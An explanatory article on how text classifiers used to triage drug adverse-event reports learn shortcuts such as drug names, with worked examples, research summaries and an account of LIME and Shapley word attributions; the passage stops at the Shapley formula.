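# Finding hidden shortcuts in safety triage classifiers with word-level explanations

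## Drug safety triage and a classifier misled by drug names

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, chiefly after they reach the market. It depends on adverse event reports, in which patients, health workers and companies describe harms they suspect a medicine caused. When more reports arrive than experts can read at once, regulators and drug companies triage them, putting the serious ones first. Some organisations now use a text classifier for part of this work. The classifier learns from past reports labelled by experts, then assigns a new report a probability for each label, here "serious" and "non-serious". It can learn a shortcut by relying on a feature, such as a drug's name, that may predict the label in the past reports without determining it. Methods that score how much each word contributes to a prediction can reveal the shortcut.

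### The over-the-counter case

*Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by Working Group XIV of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes a real triage system that misclassified some serious reports. Drug safety experts examined its predictions with LIME, a method that deletes words from a text and records how the prediction changes. They found that the model relied on the drug name. They also noticed that the missed reports concerned over-the-counter drugs, and concluded that the model had learned a false rule that these drugs are unlikely to cause serious events.

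LIME supported only part of that conclusion. It scores the words of one report, and a report on a painkiller need not contain the words "over the counter". People who knew how pharmacies sell these drugs identified the category. The published account also does not establish what the model had learned. It may have linked a handful of names separately to the label "non-serious", or it may have relied on something those drugs have in common. Either would produce the same missed reports. Testing the model on a new over-the-counter drug would distinguish the two, since a model that had learned only separate associations would have none for a name absent from its training data.

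The CIOMS report says developers could respond to such a finding by rejecting the model and using another, or by checking the training data for bias, such as a lack of serious reports on over-the-counter drugs. If the data show no such bias, they could instruct the system to ignore the drug name. The report does not say which of these the developers did or whether the misses stopped. The working group calls the example real but unpublished, and does not name the company, drug or type of model, or say how many reports were missed. The case is good evidence that this failure can occur in a triage system and that experts can find it with word scores, but it does not show how often either happens.

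The same appendix describes the case again a few pages later, under the heading of fairness, but there it presents a shortage of serious over-the-counter reports as the cause of the error, rather than something for the developers to look for. According to this second account, the system learned to classify events with the drug as non-serious because the training data contained too few serious ones. The account also mentions an explicit bias, a belief that the products were unlikely to cause serious harm, but doesn't explain whose belief it was or how it reached the model.

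The right repair depends on the cause. If the developers collected too few serious reports on these drugs, more reports would help. But over-the-counter drugs may really produce a smaller share of serious reports. In that case the data are a fair sample, and the error is that the classifier relies on the drug's name instead of the event. If the people who labelled the training reports shared the belief, some of the labels are wrong, and more reports labelled by the same people would repeat the error. The second telling also considers who would be harmed. People with little access to a doctor may depend more on over-the-counter products, so errors concentrated on those products would affect them more. The working group argues this without giving data.

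### What a report contains and what makes it serious

The French system gives a fair picture of these reports. According to *Serious Neurological Adverse Events of Ceftriaxone*, a study of the national database, health professionals in France must report suspected reactions, and patients have been able to report them voluntarily since 2011. Where possible, a recorded case includes the patient's demographic details and medical history, the suspected drug with its dose, formulation and indication, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again. Clinical pharmacologists at a regional centre validate each report before it enters the database.

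*Rapport d'activité 2025 Annexes* (2026), from the French medicines agency ANSM, counts 58,934 cases for the year, including follow-ups to earlier ones. Doctors sent 45.7% of them, pharmacists 24.6% and patients 13.7%. A classifier therefore has to handle language ranging from clinical shorthand to lay descriptions.

"Serious" is a regulatory term with a narrower meaning than the everyday word. *LiSA*, a paper on software that searches the medical literature for serious drug reactions, gives the definition of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). An event is serious if, at any dose, it does one of the following:

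- results in death;
- threatens life;
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one;
- results in persistent or significant disability or incapacity;
- is a congenital anomaly or birth defect.

Severity describes how intense an event is. A violent headache that passes by the evening is severe but non-serious under these criteria, while a moderate allergic reaction that keeps someone in hospital overnight is serious.

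Some reactions are hard to classify as serious or not. *LiSA* separates the five criteria from the "important medical event", which may matter clinically even though its outcome meets none of them. But *Atorvastatin‐Associated Liver Injury*, a study of French reports, counts a reaction as serious if it is "medically relevant", alongside death, danger to life, disability and hospitalisation. A reader can often tell from the text alone whether the patient went to hospital, but medical relevance takes judgement, and two experts may disagree. A classifier trained on their labels learns any pattern in their judgements, including any tendency to take harm from a familiar drug lightly.

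None of the five criteria refers to the drug, so a death after a cold remedy is as serious as a death after chemotherapy. Familiar drugs can also cause serious harm. Clubic's *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments* (2026) relays the French agency's reminder that an overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver severely and permanently. A drug's name can still help predict the label, because some drugs produce serious reactions more often than others. It becomes a shortcut when the classifier uses it in place of the description of what happened.

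Wording that reveals where a report came from can also act as a shortcut. In the French figures for 2025, 58% of the cases that regional centres recorded were serious, compared with 30% of the 42,102 initial cases from drug companies. A classifier trained on both could learn to recognise the phrasing of a company's safety department and lower its estimate of seriousness, regardless of what had happened to the patient.

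### From words to a probability

The simplest text classifiers count words. The model holds a weight for every word in its vocabulary. Given a report, it multiplies the number of times each word occurs by that word's weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p(\text{serious}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the count of word $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is the constant. A positive weight makes a "serious" label more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

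An invented example shows how a drug name can override the rest of a report. Suppose a classifier has learned a weight of 2 for "hospital", 1 for "jaundice" and −3 for "paracetamol", with a constant of −0.5 and zero for all other words. A report describes a patient who took paracetamol, developed jaundice and went to hospital. The weights and constant add up to −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38 that the report is serious, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 labels it non-serious. If the report described the same condition but named a drug with a weight of zero, the sum would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92, and the classifier would label it serious.

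Practical systems often refine this scheme with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives less weight to words that occur in many reports, so "jaundice" counts for more than "patient". Developers may also replace the weighted sum with a large collection of small decision trees, in which the effect of one word can depend on which others are present. Plain word counts still ignore word order, so "Went to hospital, no need for surgery" and "no need for hospital, went to surgery" get the same counts.

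Transformer models keep the word order. They split the text into word pieces (a rare drug name may become several) and represent each piece as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists with information from the other pieces, so "hospital" ends up with different numbers in "sent to hospital" and "no need for hospital". A final step turns the result into a probability. Transformers are usually trained on a large body of general text before they are trained on safety reports, and they may retain associations with well-known drug names from that earlier training.

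In *Language models in pharmacovigilance*, Salvo, Crupi and Cholle (2026) reviewed both families of methods and found the older ones transparent and efficient but weak on the varied language of clinical narratives. Transformers and large language models handled context better, but their reduced transparency was among the obstacles to regulatory acceptance. In the invented example, anyone can open the model and read the −3 next to "paracetamol". In a transformer, the name's influence is spread over millions of parameters and changes with the surrounding sentence, so developers need a separate method to estimate it.

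### Recall, precision and the cost of a missed report

Recall and precision measure how well a triage classifier works. Recall is the share of serious reports that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged reports that are serious. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports are serious, and the classifier flags 250 reports, of which 170 are serious. Its recall is 170 out of 200, or 85%, and its precision is 170 out of 250, or 68%. Experts read 80 non-serious reports early, while 30 serious reports wait among the unflagged ones.

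Missing a serious report is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm takes up an expert's time, since someone must read the report and correct its label. A missed serious report delays the assessment of a real harm, indefinitely if nobody returns to the lower-priority pile. Individual reports do lead to action. French regional centres picked out 724 noteworthy cases in 2025, about one for every 81 they recorded, and ANSM counts 905 risk-reduction measures that followed from them, including labelling changes and warnings to prescribers.

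Developers can build this imbalance into the cut-off. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and the probabilities are accurate, flagging every report with a probability above 1 in 10 minimizes the expected harm. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but reduces precision. The paracetamol report from the example, which scored 0.38, would now reach an expert in good time. But a lower cut-off protects poorly against a strong shortcut. If the shortcut's weight were −6 instead of −3, the same report would score 0.03 and stay in the lower pile.

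Overall recall can also hide the problem. Suppose that 20 of the 200 serious reports concern over-the-counter drugs, and that the classifier catches only 2 of these but 168 of the other 180. Recall is 10% for the over-the-counter drugs and 93% for the rest, yet 85% overall. A drug-name shortcut removes nearly all the serious reports on a drug, so an expert would not see that several patients had suffered the same harm. If the misses were scattered across drugs, the expert would still see most of the serious reports on each one and could notice the pattern.

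### Where such classifiers are in use

There is little public information about deployed systems. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists "pharmacovigilance triage" as one use of the AI tools in a catalogue for the European network of medicines regulators, but does not describe the triage tools. Companies have told the agency that they use or are exploring AI for report intake, coding and medical review. Sweden's Medical Products Agency has built its own triage models. The CIOMS report describes InfoViP, a US Food and Drug Administration platform that highlights relevant passages of a report in colour for the medical reviewer and picks out reports with enough information to assess.

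The best-documented case is from France. Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Artificial Intelligence to Support the Automatic Coding of Patient Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*, trained and tested classifiers on 11,633 patient reports that 27 regional centres had coded between March 2017 and December 2020. The classifiers had to identify the reaction and, the harder task, judge whether it was serious. The best model for seriousness combined FastText, which represents words using their fragments, with boosted decision trees. It reached an AUC of 0.85, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen serious report above a randomly chosen non-serious one 85% of the time. A version built on CamemBERT, a French transformer, reached 0.84.

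Both versions had an F-measure of 0.63. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, so quite different classifiers can have the same score. A classifier with 63% recall and 63% precision would score 0.63, and so would one with 90% recall and 48% precision, which is far preferable for triage. Neither AUC nor the F-measure is broken down by drug, so an over-the-counter shortcut could not have shown up in either. Nothing in the study's results suggests that there was one.

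Health authorities began using the system in January 2021 for reports on COVID-19 vaccines. That April, ANSM's *Lancement de la nouvelle application nationale de pharmacovigilance* (2021) announced a new national database application with an AI module to categorise and pre-code adverse effects for the regional centres. In *COVID-19 vaccination campaign safety* (2023), the developer, Synapse Medicine, presents the technology as a way to let safety teams concentrate on the most severe cases. *Serious Neurological Adverse Events of Ceftriaxone* describes a procedure in which clinical pharmacologists at the regional centres validate reports before they enter the national database. This review limits the damage that a shortcut can do, but it corrects a wrong label only if the expert disagrees with it, and an expert who thinks of the drug as harmless may let the label stand.

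It is unclear whether the French module still runs. *Use of artificial Intelligence-Based Assistant Tool* (Salvo, Létinier and colleagues, October 2024) presented feedback on an AI assistant from staff of the French centres. The editorial that opens ANSM's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) names a data strategy and a trial chatbot for the agency's own staff as the year's digital steps, but does not mention the sorting of reports. The pressure behind the original roll-out has eased, as reports from patients fell from 64,957 in 2021 to 8,065 in 2025.

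The mix of reports has also changed. Across all reporters, about 30% of the cases that the regional centres recorded in 2021 were serious, compared with 58% in 2025. This shift changes a classifier's precision even if the model stays the same. A classifier that catches 80% of serious reports and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have a precision of 63% with the 2021 mix and 85% with the 2025 mix.

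## How a text classifier learns a shortcut from its training data

A classifier learns whatever features separate the labels in its training data, even features unrelated to what the labels mean. A spurious correlation is an association in the data between a label and a feature that does not determine it. A model that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use.

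### Association, use and error

An expert who suspects that a drug name is a shortcut needs to check whether the name goes with one label in the training data, whether the model uses the name, and whether using it causes errors. Counting words in the training reports can answer only the first question. Answering the second requires changing the name and checking whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (2026), a system for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, does this to separate correlations in a dataset from those a model depends on. The shortcut causes errors only in reports where the name is associated with one label but the other is correct.

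In an invented example where the answers differ, a training set holds 1,000 serious and 1,000 non-serious reports. Drug A, an over-the-counter product, appears in 10 of the serious reports and 160 of the non-serious ones. The word "hospital" appears in 400 of the serious reports and 50 of the non-serious ones.

A naive Bayes classifier turns these counts into odds. It starts from the ratio of serious to non-serious reports, here 1. For each word it finds, it multiplies the odds by the share of serious reports that contain the word, divided by the share of non-serious reports that do. This version ignores absent words. A report that contains both "drug A" and "hospital" gets

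$$\text{odds} = \frac{1000}{1000} \times \frac{10/1000}{160/1000} \times \frac{400/1000}{50/1000} = 1 \times \frac{1}{16} \times 8 = \frac{1}{2}$$

Odds of 1/2 correspond to a probability of 0.33, so the classifier misses this report if it flags only those that score above 0.5. Without the drug name, the odds would be 8 and the probability 0.89. The logarithms of the two factors, −2.77 for "drug A" and 2.08 for "hospital", add up like the weights in a word-count model.

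So the drug name is associated with the non-serious label, and the classifier uses it. If the patient stayed in hospital, the report is serious and the classifier wrongly labels it non-serious. But if the report also contains "intensive care", which multiplies the odds by 20, the odds rise to 10 and the probability to 0.91, so the classifier flags the report despite the drug name.

The score of 0.33 is correct if words occur independently of one another within each label, as naive Bayes assumes. In that case, 4 of the 10 serious reports on drug A and 8 of the 160 non-serious ones mention a hospital, so a third of the reports that mention both the drug and a hospital are serious. But the reports also contain other words. One patient "spent three nights in hospital" and another "did not need to go to hospital", and a person who reads either sentence doesn't need the drug's name to judge whether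 the report is serious.

### Genuine and spurious words

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a correlation between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. In film reviews, "masterpiece" is a genuine sign of a positive review, while "Spielberg" is a spurious one, because his films tend to get good reviews but his name expresses no opinion. A large weight does not show that a word is genuine, since in their model the name of the actor Steven Seagal counted more heavily towards a negative review than the word "failure" did.

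To tell the two apart automatically, they compared sentences in which different words appeared in similar contexts. Replacing "refreshing" with "rare" in "it's refreshing to see a movie that" gave a sentence with the opposite label. A sentence about the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin", and both were positive. They then trained a second classifier on a few hundred hand-labelled words to recognise spurious ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 across four datasets, so it was useful for ranking suspect words but made many mistakes, often on words too rare to have good matches.

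A drug name is harder to classify as a shortcut than "Spielberg" because it carries information about risk. Seriousness depends on the outcome, so if a report makes clear that the patient went to hospital because of the reaction, the drug name should not change the label, and a classifier that lets it do so is using a shortcut. If the only detail in the report is that the patient "felt very unwell", a triage system may reasonably use the name to decide how soon someone should read the report.

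Counting how often a word occurs with each label does not reveal this distinction. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, examined a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of the examples containing it had the same label. About 27% of the vocabulary met this test, and 41% of the training examples contained such a word. In the invented data, both "drug A" (94% of its reports are non-serious) and "hospital" (89% are serious) would qualify. Some words would also qualify by chance. If the two labels are equally common, a word that is unrelated to the label and occurs three times has a one in four chance of having the same label each time.

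Du and colleagues follow an earlier argument that no single word should carry information about the label, which would make every correlation between a single word and the label spurious. The phrase "no need for hospital" supports this view, because a classifier that responds to "hospital" alone will misclassify it. But Wang and Culotta's distinction is more useful for someone reviewing a triage system, because the classifier needs to read "hospital" in context, while the drug name should have no effect on a report that already describes a hospital stay.

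### Why ordinary testing hides the fault

Developers usually test the classifier on reports held out from the same collection, so the test set contains the same correlations as the training set. In the example, the ten serious reports on drug A make up 1% of all serious reports, so a classifier that misses all ten loses only one percentage point of recall.

The shortcut can even improve overall accuracy. In a test set with the same make-up as the training data, a classifier that uses only the word "hospital" flags the 12 of the 170 drug A reports that contain it. It catches 4 serious reports, misses 6 and raises 8 false alarms, for 14 errors. A classifier that also uses the drug name flags none of the 170 and makes only 10 errors. Accuracy is higher, but recall on drug A falls from 40% to zero.

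Wang and Culotta measured the same trade-off by splitting their test data into a majority group, where a spurious word pointed to the correct label, and a minority group, where it pointed to the wrong one. As they removed spurious words from the sentiment classifiers, AUC in the minority group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for book reviews, while AUC in the majority group fell by about 20 points. Overall performance gradually declined because the majority group was larger, so a developer who looked only at the combined figure would have put the spurious words back.

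Such testing also assumes that future reports will resemble past ones. Suppose a contaminated batch of drug A puts 100 people in hospital. The classifier still divides the odds by 16 whenever a report names drug A, so a report that also contains "hospital" but no other strong evidence scores 0.33. Past reports are a poor guide to new harms, and finding new harms is a main reason for collecting reports.

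### How the correlation enters the data

Researchers found this problem early in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and they often used negation when asked for a contradiction. For example, given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was not taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It chose the right label for about 67% of examples in the SNLI dataset and 53% in MultiNLI, although the task requires comparing both sentences.

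These clues still appear in recent experiments. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small transformer trained on only the second sentence of each pair reached 61.6% accuracy on SNLI. Always choosing the same label gives 33.3%, and the same transformer trained on both sentences reached 89.4%. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words most characteristic of "contradiction" were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". These results show that the clues are associated with the labels. A model that sees both sentences may reach the same answers by comparing them, so whether it uses the clues has to be tested separately.

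*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found these clues in data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on sentences from other models than on sentences written by people. A developer who fills a gap in the safety reports with synthetic reports could therefore add new clues.

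In drug safety, the choice of which reports to collect can create correlations in the training data. Suppose hospitals sent another 70 serious reports on drug A to a separate archive that the developers did not use. Including them would raise the number of serious reports on the drug in the training data from 10 to 80. If "hospital" kept its factor of 8, a report with both words would have odds of 4 and a probability of 0.80, and the classifier would flag it.

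A shared cause can produce the same pattern even if no report is missing. People who treat themselves with over-the-counter drugs may be healthier on average than people on prescription medicines, and so less likely to be hospitalized. The drug name is then a sign of a healthier patient. Phrasing typical of one source, such as a company's safety department, becomes predictive in the same way, because the source affects both a report's wording and the chance that the case is serious.

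Form templates can put the label into the text. For example, a form might print the heading "Reason for seriousness" only after an assessor has marked the case as serious. In the archive, this heading would predict the label perfectly, but a new report would lack it because nobody has assessed the case yet, so the classifier would lose the feature it relied on. Biased labelling is the hardest source of shortcuts to detect, because the test labels contain the same bias and developers therefore count the classifier's mistakes as correct answers.

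In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built three of these mechanisms into ordinary text data. In the first, they inserted an extra token, determined by the label, throughout the text. In the second, a hidden cause influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, they chose which texts to keep so that an irrelevant feature usually agreed with the label. They trained a simple classifier on the output of DistilBERT, a small transformer, and tested it on texts where the correlation was reversed.

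| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the feature | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| Common cause | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| Selection of texts | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

Each cell shows accuracy on data like the training set, then accuracy after the reversal. Every mechanism produced a damaging shortcut on every dataset. The rows can't be used to rank the mechanisms, because the features and the amount of label noise differed. A complete reversal is harsher than anything a triage system is likely to face.

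When Grunenwald and colleagues made more of the training labels wrong, the classifier relied more on the shortcut, because the genuine evidence now predicted the labels less well. They also trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies, in data where the person's gender nearly always matched the profession's typical gender. When the match was reversed, accuracy averaged 28% for pairs of similar professions, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58% for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. By analogy, a drug name should have most influence where experts disagree about whether a reaction was "medically relevant" and the text gives little help.

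### Why training favours simple, frequent cues

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and the model can do this quickly by relying on a frequent word that nearly always appears with the same label. When Du and colleagues gave their models the examples with biased words first, the error fell faster than when they shuffled the data. It fell more slowly than with shuffled data when those examples came last.

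Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for this head start. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious and the genuine feature. In an idealised neural network, the spurious feature dominates early training if

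$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the shortcut feature agrees with the label half the time, and the left side is zero. At $\alpha = 0.95$, it keeps 90% of its strength, so it needs to be only slightly stronger than the genuine feature. During this early phase, the model does worse than guessing on examples that contradict the shortcut. The theorem does not cover the rest of training. In an experiment with bird photographs, the background's effect on the output settled much sooner than the bird's.

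Further training does not always correct a network's early preference for an easy feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined two images, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or truck. Either image alone was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and larger networks did the same. Once the networks could predict every label from the digit, no error remained to make them learn the harder distinction between cars and trucks.

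In real data the easy feature usually leaves some errors, and then the number of examples matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The cost of a model $p$ is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a rule based on drug names takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per report, while a rule that reads the outcome takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The outcome rule becomes cheaper only above 4,500 reports, the point at which the saving of 0.2 bits per report has paid for the extra 900 bits.

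Under this theory, more data can make a classifier less safe. With enough examples, it can learn complicated cues that are specific to one source, such as the habits of each company's safety department, and these may fail when a new company starts reporting. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, and report that neural networks changed features in the order it predicted. The theory can't give a safe number of reports, because the sizes of the two rules are unknown in practice. But it does explain why a drug with ten serious reports is at risk in a large dataset, since so few reports contradict the name that the classifier gains very little by reading the outcomes correctly.

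### Which language models take shortcuts

Transformers can represent context, so they might rely less on single words. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, tested this by planting seven kinds of shortcut in review and emotion datasets. For the simplest, they inserted "honestly" into restaurant reviews, with a probability that rose from zero for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star ones. Other shortcuts used synonyms of "honestly", the mention of a country rather than a city, formal rather than casual language, or the style of Shakespeare rather than Hemingway. They trained each model on the altered data, then compared its performance on a similar test set and on one with the pattern reversed.

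The table shows how much macro F1, the F-measure averaged over the labels, drops on the restaurant reviews. BERT is an older and much smaller transformer than the three Llama models.

| Planted shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Synonyms | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Country or city | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
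| Formal or casual | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Author's style | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The Llama models were usually more robust than BERT, but larger or newer models were not reliably more robust. The largest drop, 0.56, was not statistically significant, which suggests that results varied widely between training runs. The results for formal language are firmer, and there the newest model lost the most, perhaps because a model that recognises style better can also exploit it better. Patients and doctors also differ in how formally they write reports.

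The country and city test is also relevant to the over-the-counter case, where it was unclear whether the classifier had learned separate drug names or a category. Zhou and colleagues used different places for training and testing, and BERT's performance still collapsed when they reversed the pattern, so it had learned something about countries and cities in general. A transformer could likewise apply a false rule about over-the-counter drugs to a product that appears in none of its training reports, provided the name appeared in its earlier training on general text.

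These planted patterns were far stronger than most natural ones. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied a rarer cue that closely resembles a drug name. They placed one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, so the names appeared in only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. Replacing the original names in positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name reduced accuracy from 84% to 54%. Using the "positive" actor's name in negative reviews reduced it from 70% to 33%, making the average loss 33 percentage points.

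At a frequency of 1%, the classifier followed the misleading name in almost every case. Even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its usual label only 80% of the time, accuracy on misleading reviews fell by 4 points. Drug A appears in 8.5% of the invented training reports and matches its usual label 94% of the time, so it is well within the harmful range. The effect might be weaker in long safety reports, though, because these reviews were only about two sentences long.

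Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the shortcut inside the model. Early layers retrieved information linked to the name, and a few components called attention heads in the late layers used it to shift the output towards one label. When the researchers copied this pathway's activity into reviews with a neutral name, they reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews. The name could therefore sway the decision largely regardless of the rest of the sentence.

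A large generative model can classify reports without training on the task if a developer describes the labels in a prompt. This avoids the correlations in the local archive but not those the model learned in its original training. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether patients used drugs, based on the social history in their medical notes. Among patients with no recorded drug use, the model wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of notes that documented drinking and 29% of those that did not.

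Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the rate from 66% to 55%. The mentions therefore have a causal effect, but they account for only 11 points of a 37-point gap, so something else in those notes must explain the rest. Three worked examples in the prompt lowered the rate to 48%, and an instruction to reason step by step lowered it to 34%. Specialised medical training did not help, as a medical version of Llama given three examples was wrong in 67% of the notes that documented drinking.

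Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether hospital discharge summaries documented each of 16 diseases, and changed only the word for the patient's gender in the prompt. The answer changed in 9.7% of summaries for gout, 53.5% for hypertension, and about 25% overall. Like a drug name, gender can affect how likely a disease is without changing what a particular summary documents. The summary determines the correct answer, so at least one answer in every changed pair was wrong.

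## Scoring words by deleting them: LIME and Shapley values

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner chose the word for the patient's gender before they tested its effect, but an expert looking at a misclassified safety report usually doesn't know which word to test. Feature attribution methods suggest candidates by giving every word in the report an attribution score, which is positive if the word pushes the prediction towards "serious" and negative if it pushes the prediction away. The simplest of these methods delete words, as LIME did in the over-the-counter case, and need no access to the classifier's internals.

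### One word at a time

The most direct approach is to delete a single word and subtract the new probability from the original one. In the invented naive Bayes example, the report contains "drug A" and "hospital", so there are four possible variants:

| Words left in the report | Odds | Probability of "serious" |
|---|---|---|
| "drug A" and "hospital" | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| "hospital" only | 8 | 0.89 |
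| "drug A" only | 1/16 | 0.06 |
| neither | 1 | 0.50 |

Deleting "drug A" raises the probability from 0.33 to 0.89, so it scores −0.56. Deleting "hospital" lowers the probability to 0.06, so it scores +0.27. Both signs are right, and the drug name correctly has the larger effect. But the scores add up to −0.28, while the two words together change the probability by only −0.17, from 0.50 to 0.33. The totals differ because each word's effect on the probability depends on whether the other is present.

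The method fails when either of two words is enough to change the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.3 to any report that contains "paracetamol" or the French brand name "Doliprane", and 0.9 to the same report without either. If a report contains both names, deleting one leaves the probability at 0.3, so each name scores zero. Together, however, they lower the probability by 0.6.

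### LIME step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets around this by deleting many words at once, in many random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier that returns a probability. For a text, it works as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the report. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, then records which words a variant keeps.
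2. Create $N$ variants. For each one, pick at random how many words to delete, then pick which ones.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record the probability.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros, using at most $K$ words.
6. Read the coefficient of each word as its attribution score.

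Formally, LIME looks for the explanation $g$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for variant $z$, and $g(z')$ is the linear model's estimate of it. The kernel $\pi_x$ turns the distance $D$ between the variant and the original report $x$ into a weight, and its width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ is infinite if the explanation uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise. Finding the best $K$ words would take too long, so LIME first selects $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of those words by least squares.

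The user therefore has to choose $N$, $K$ and $\sigma$. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 variants in their simulated experiments. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. They showed people six or ten words per text, so people would not see a shortcut that ranked eleventh.

The kernel width is the hardest choice. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the default software does. It measures the cosine distance between the two strings of ones and zeros, which depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words that the variant has lost:

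$$\text{weight} = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25 \text{ by default}$$

A variant missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. The software is equally likely to delete any number of words, so a typical variant is missing about half. Much of the evidence for a "local" explanation therefore comes from texts that differ greatly from the report.

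Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and changing it can flip the sign of a word's score. In one of their documents, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

The width also matters in the invented example. If all four variants have equal weight, the regression gives −0.50 for "drug A" and +0.33 for "hospital". With the default width, the original has weight 1, each one-word variant about 0.50, and the empty text only 0.0003. The regression then fits the first three almost exactly, and the empty text has almost no effect. The resulting scores are −0.56 and +0.27, the same as from deleting one word at a time.

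For simple classifiers, LIME's scores match what can be read directly from the model. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that when the classifier is a weighted sum of TF-IDF values and the kernel is wide, each word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the output.

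LIME also exposed a shortcut in a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. "Posting", a word in the message header, was among the highest-scoring words. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In a text classifier the players are words and the payoff is the predicted probability. Starting from an empty text, one adds the words back in some order and credits each with the change it causes. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

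$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

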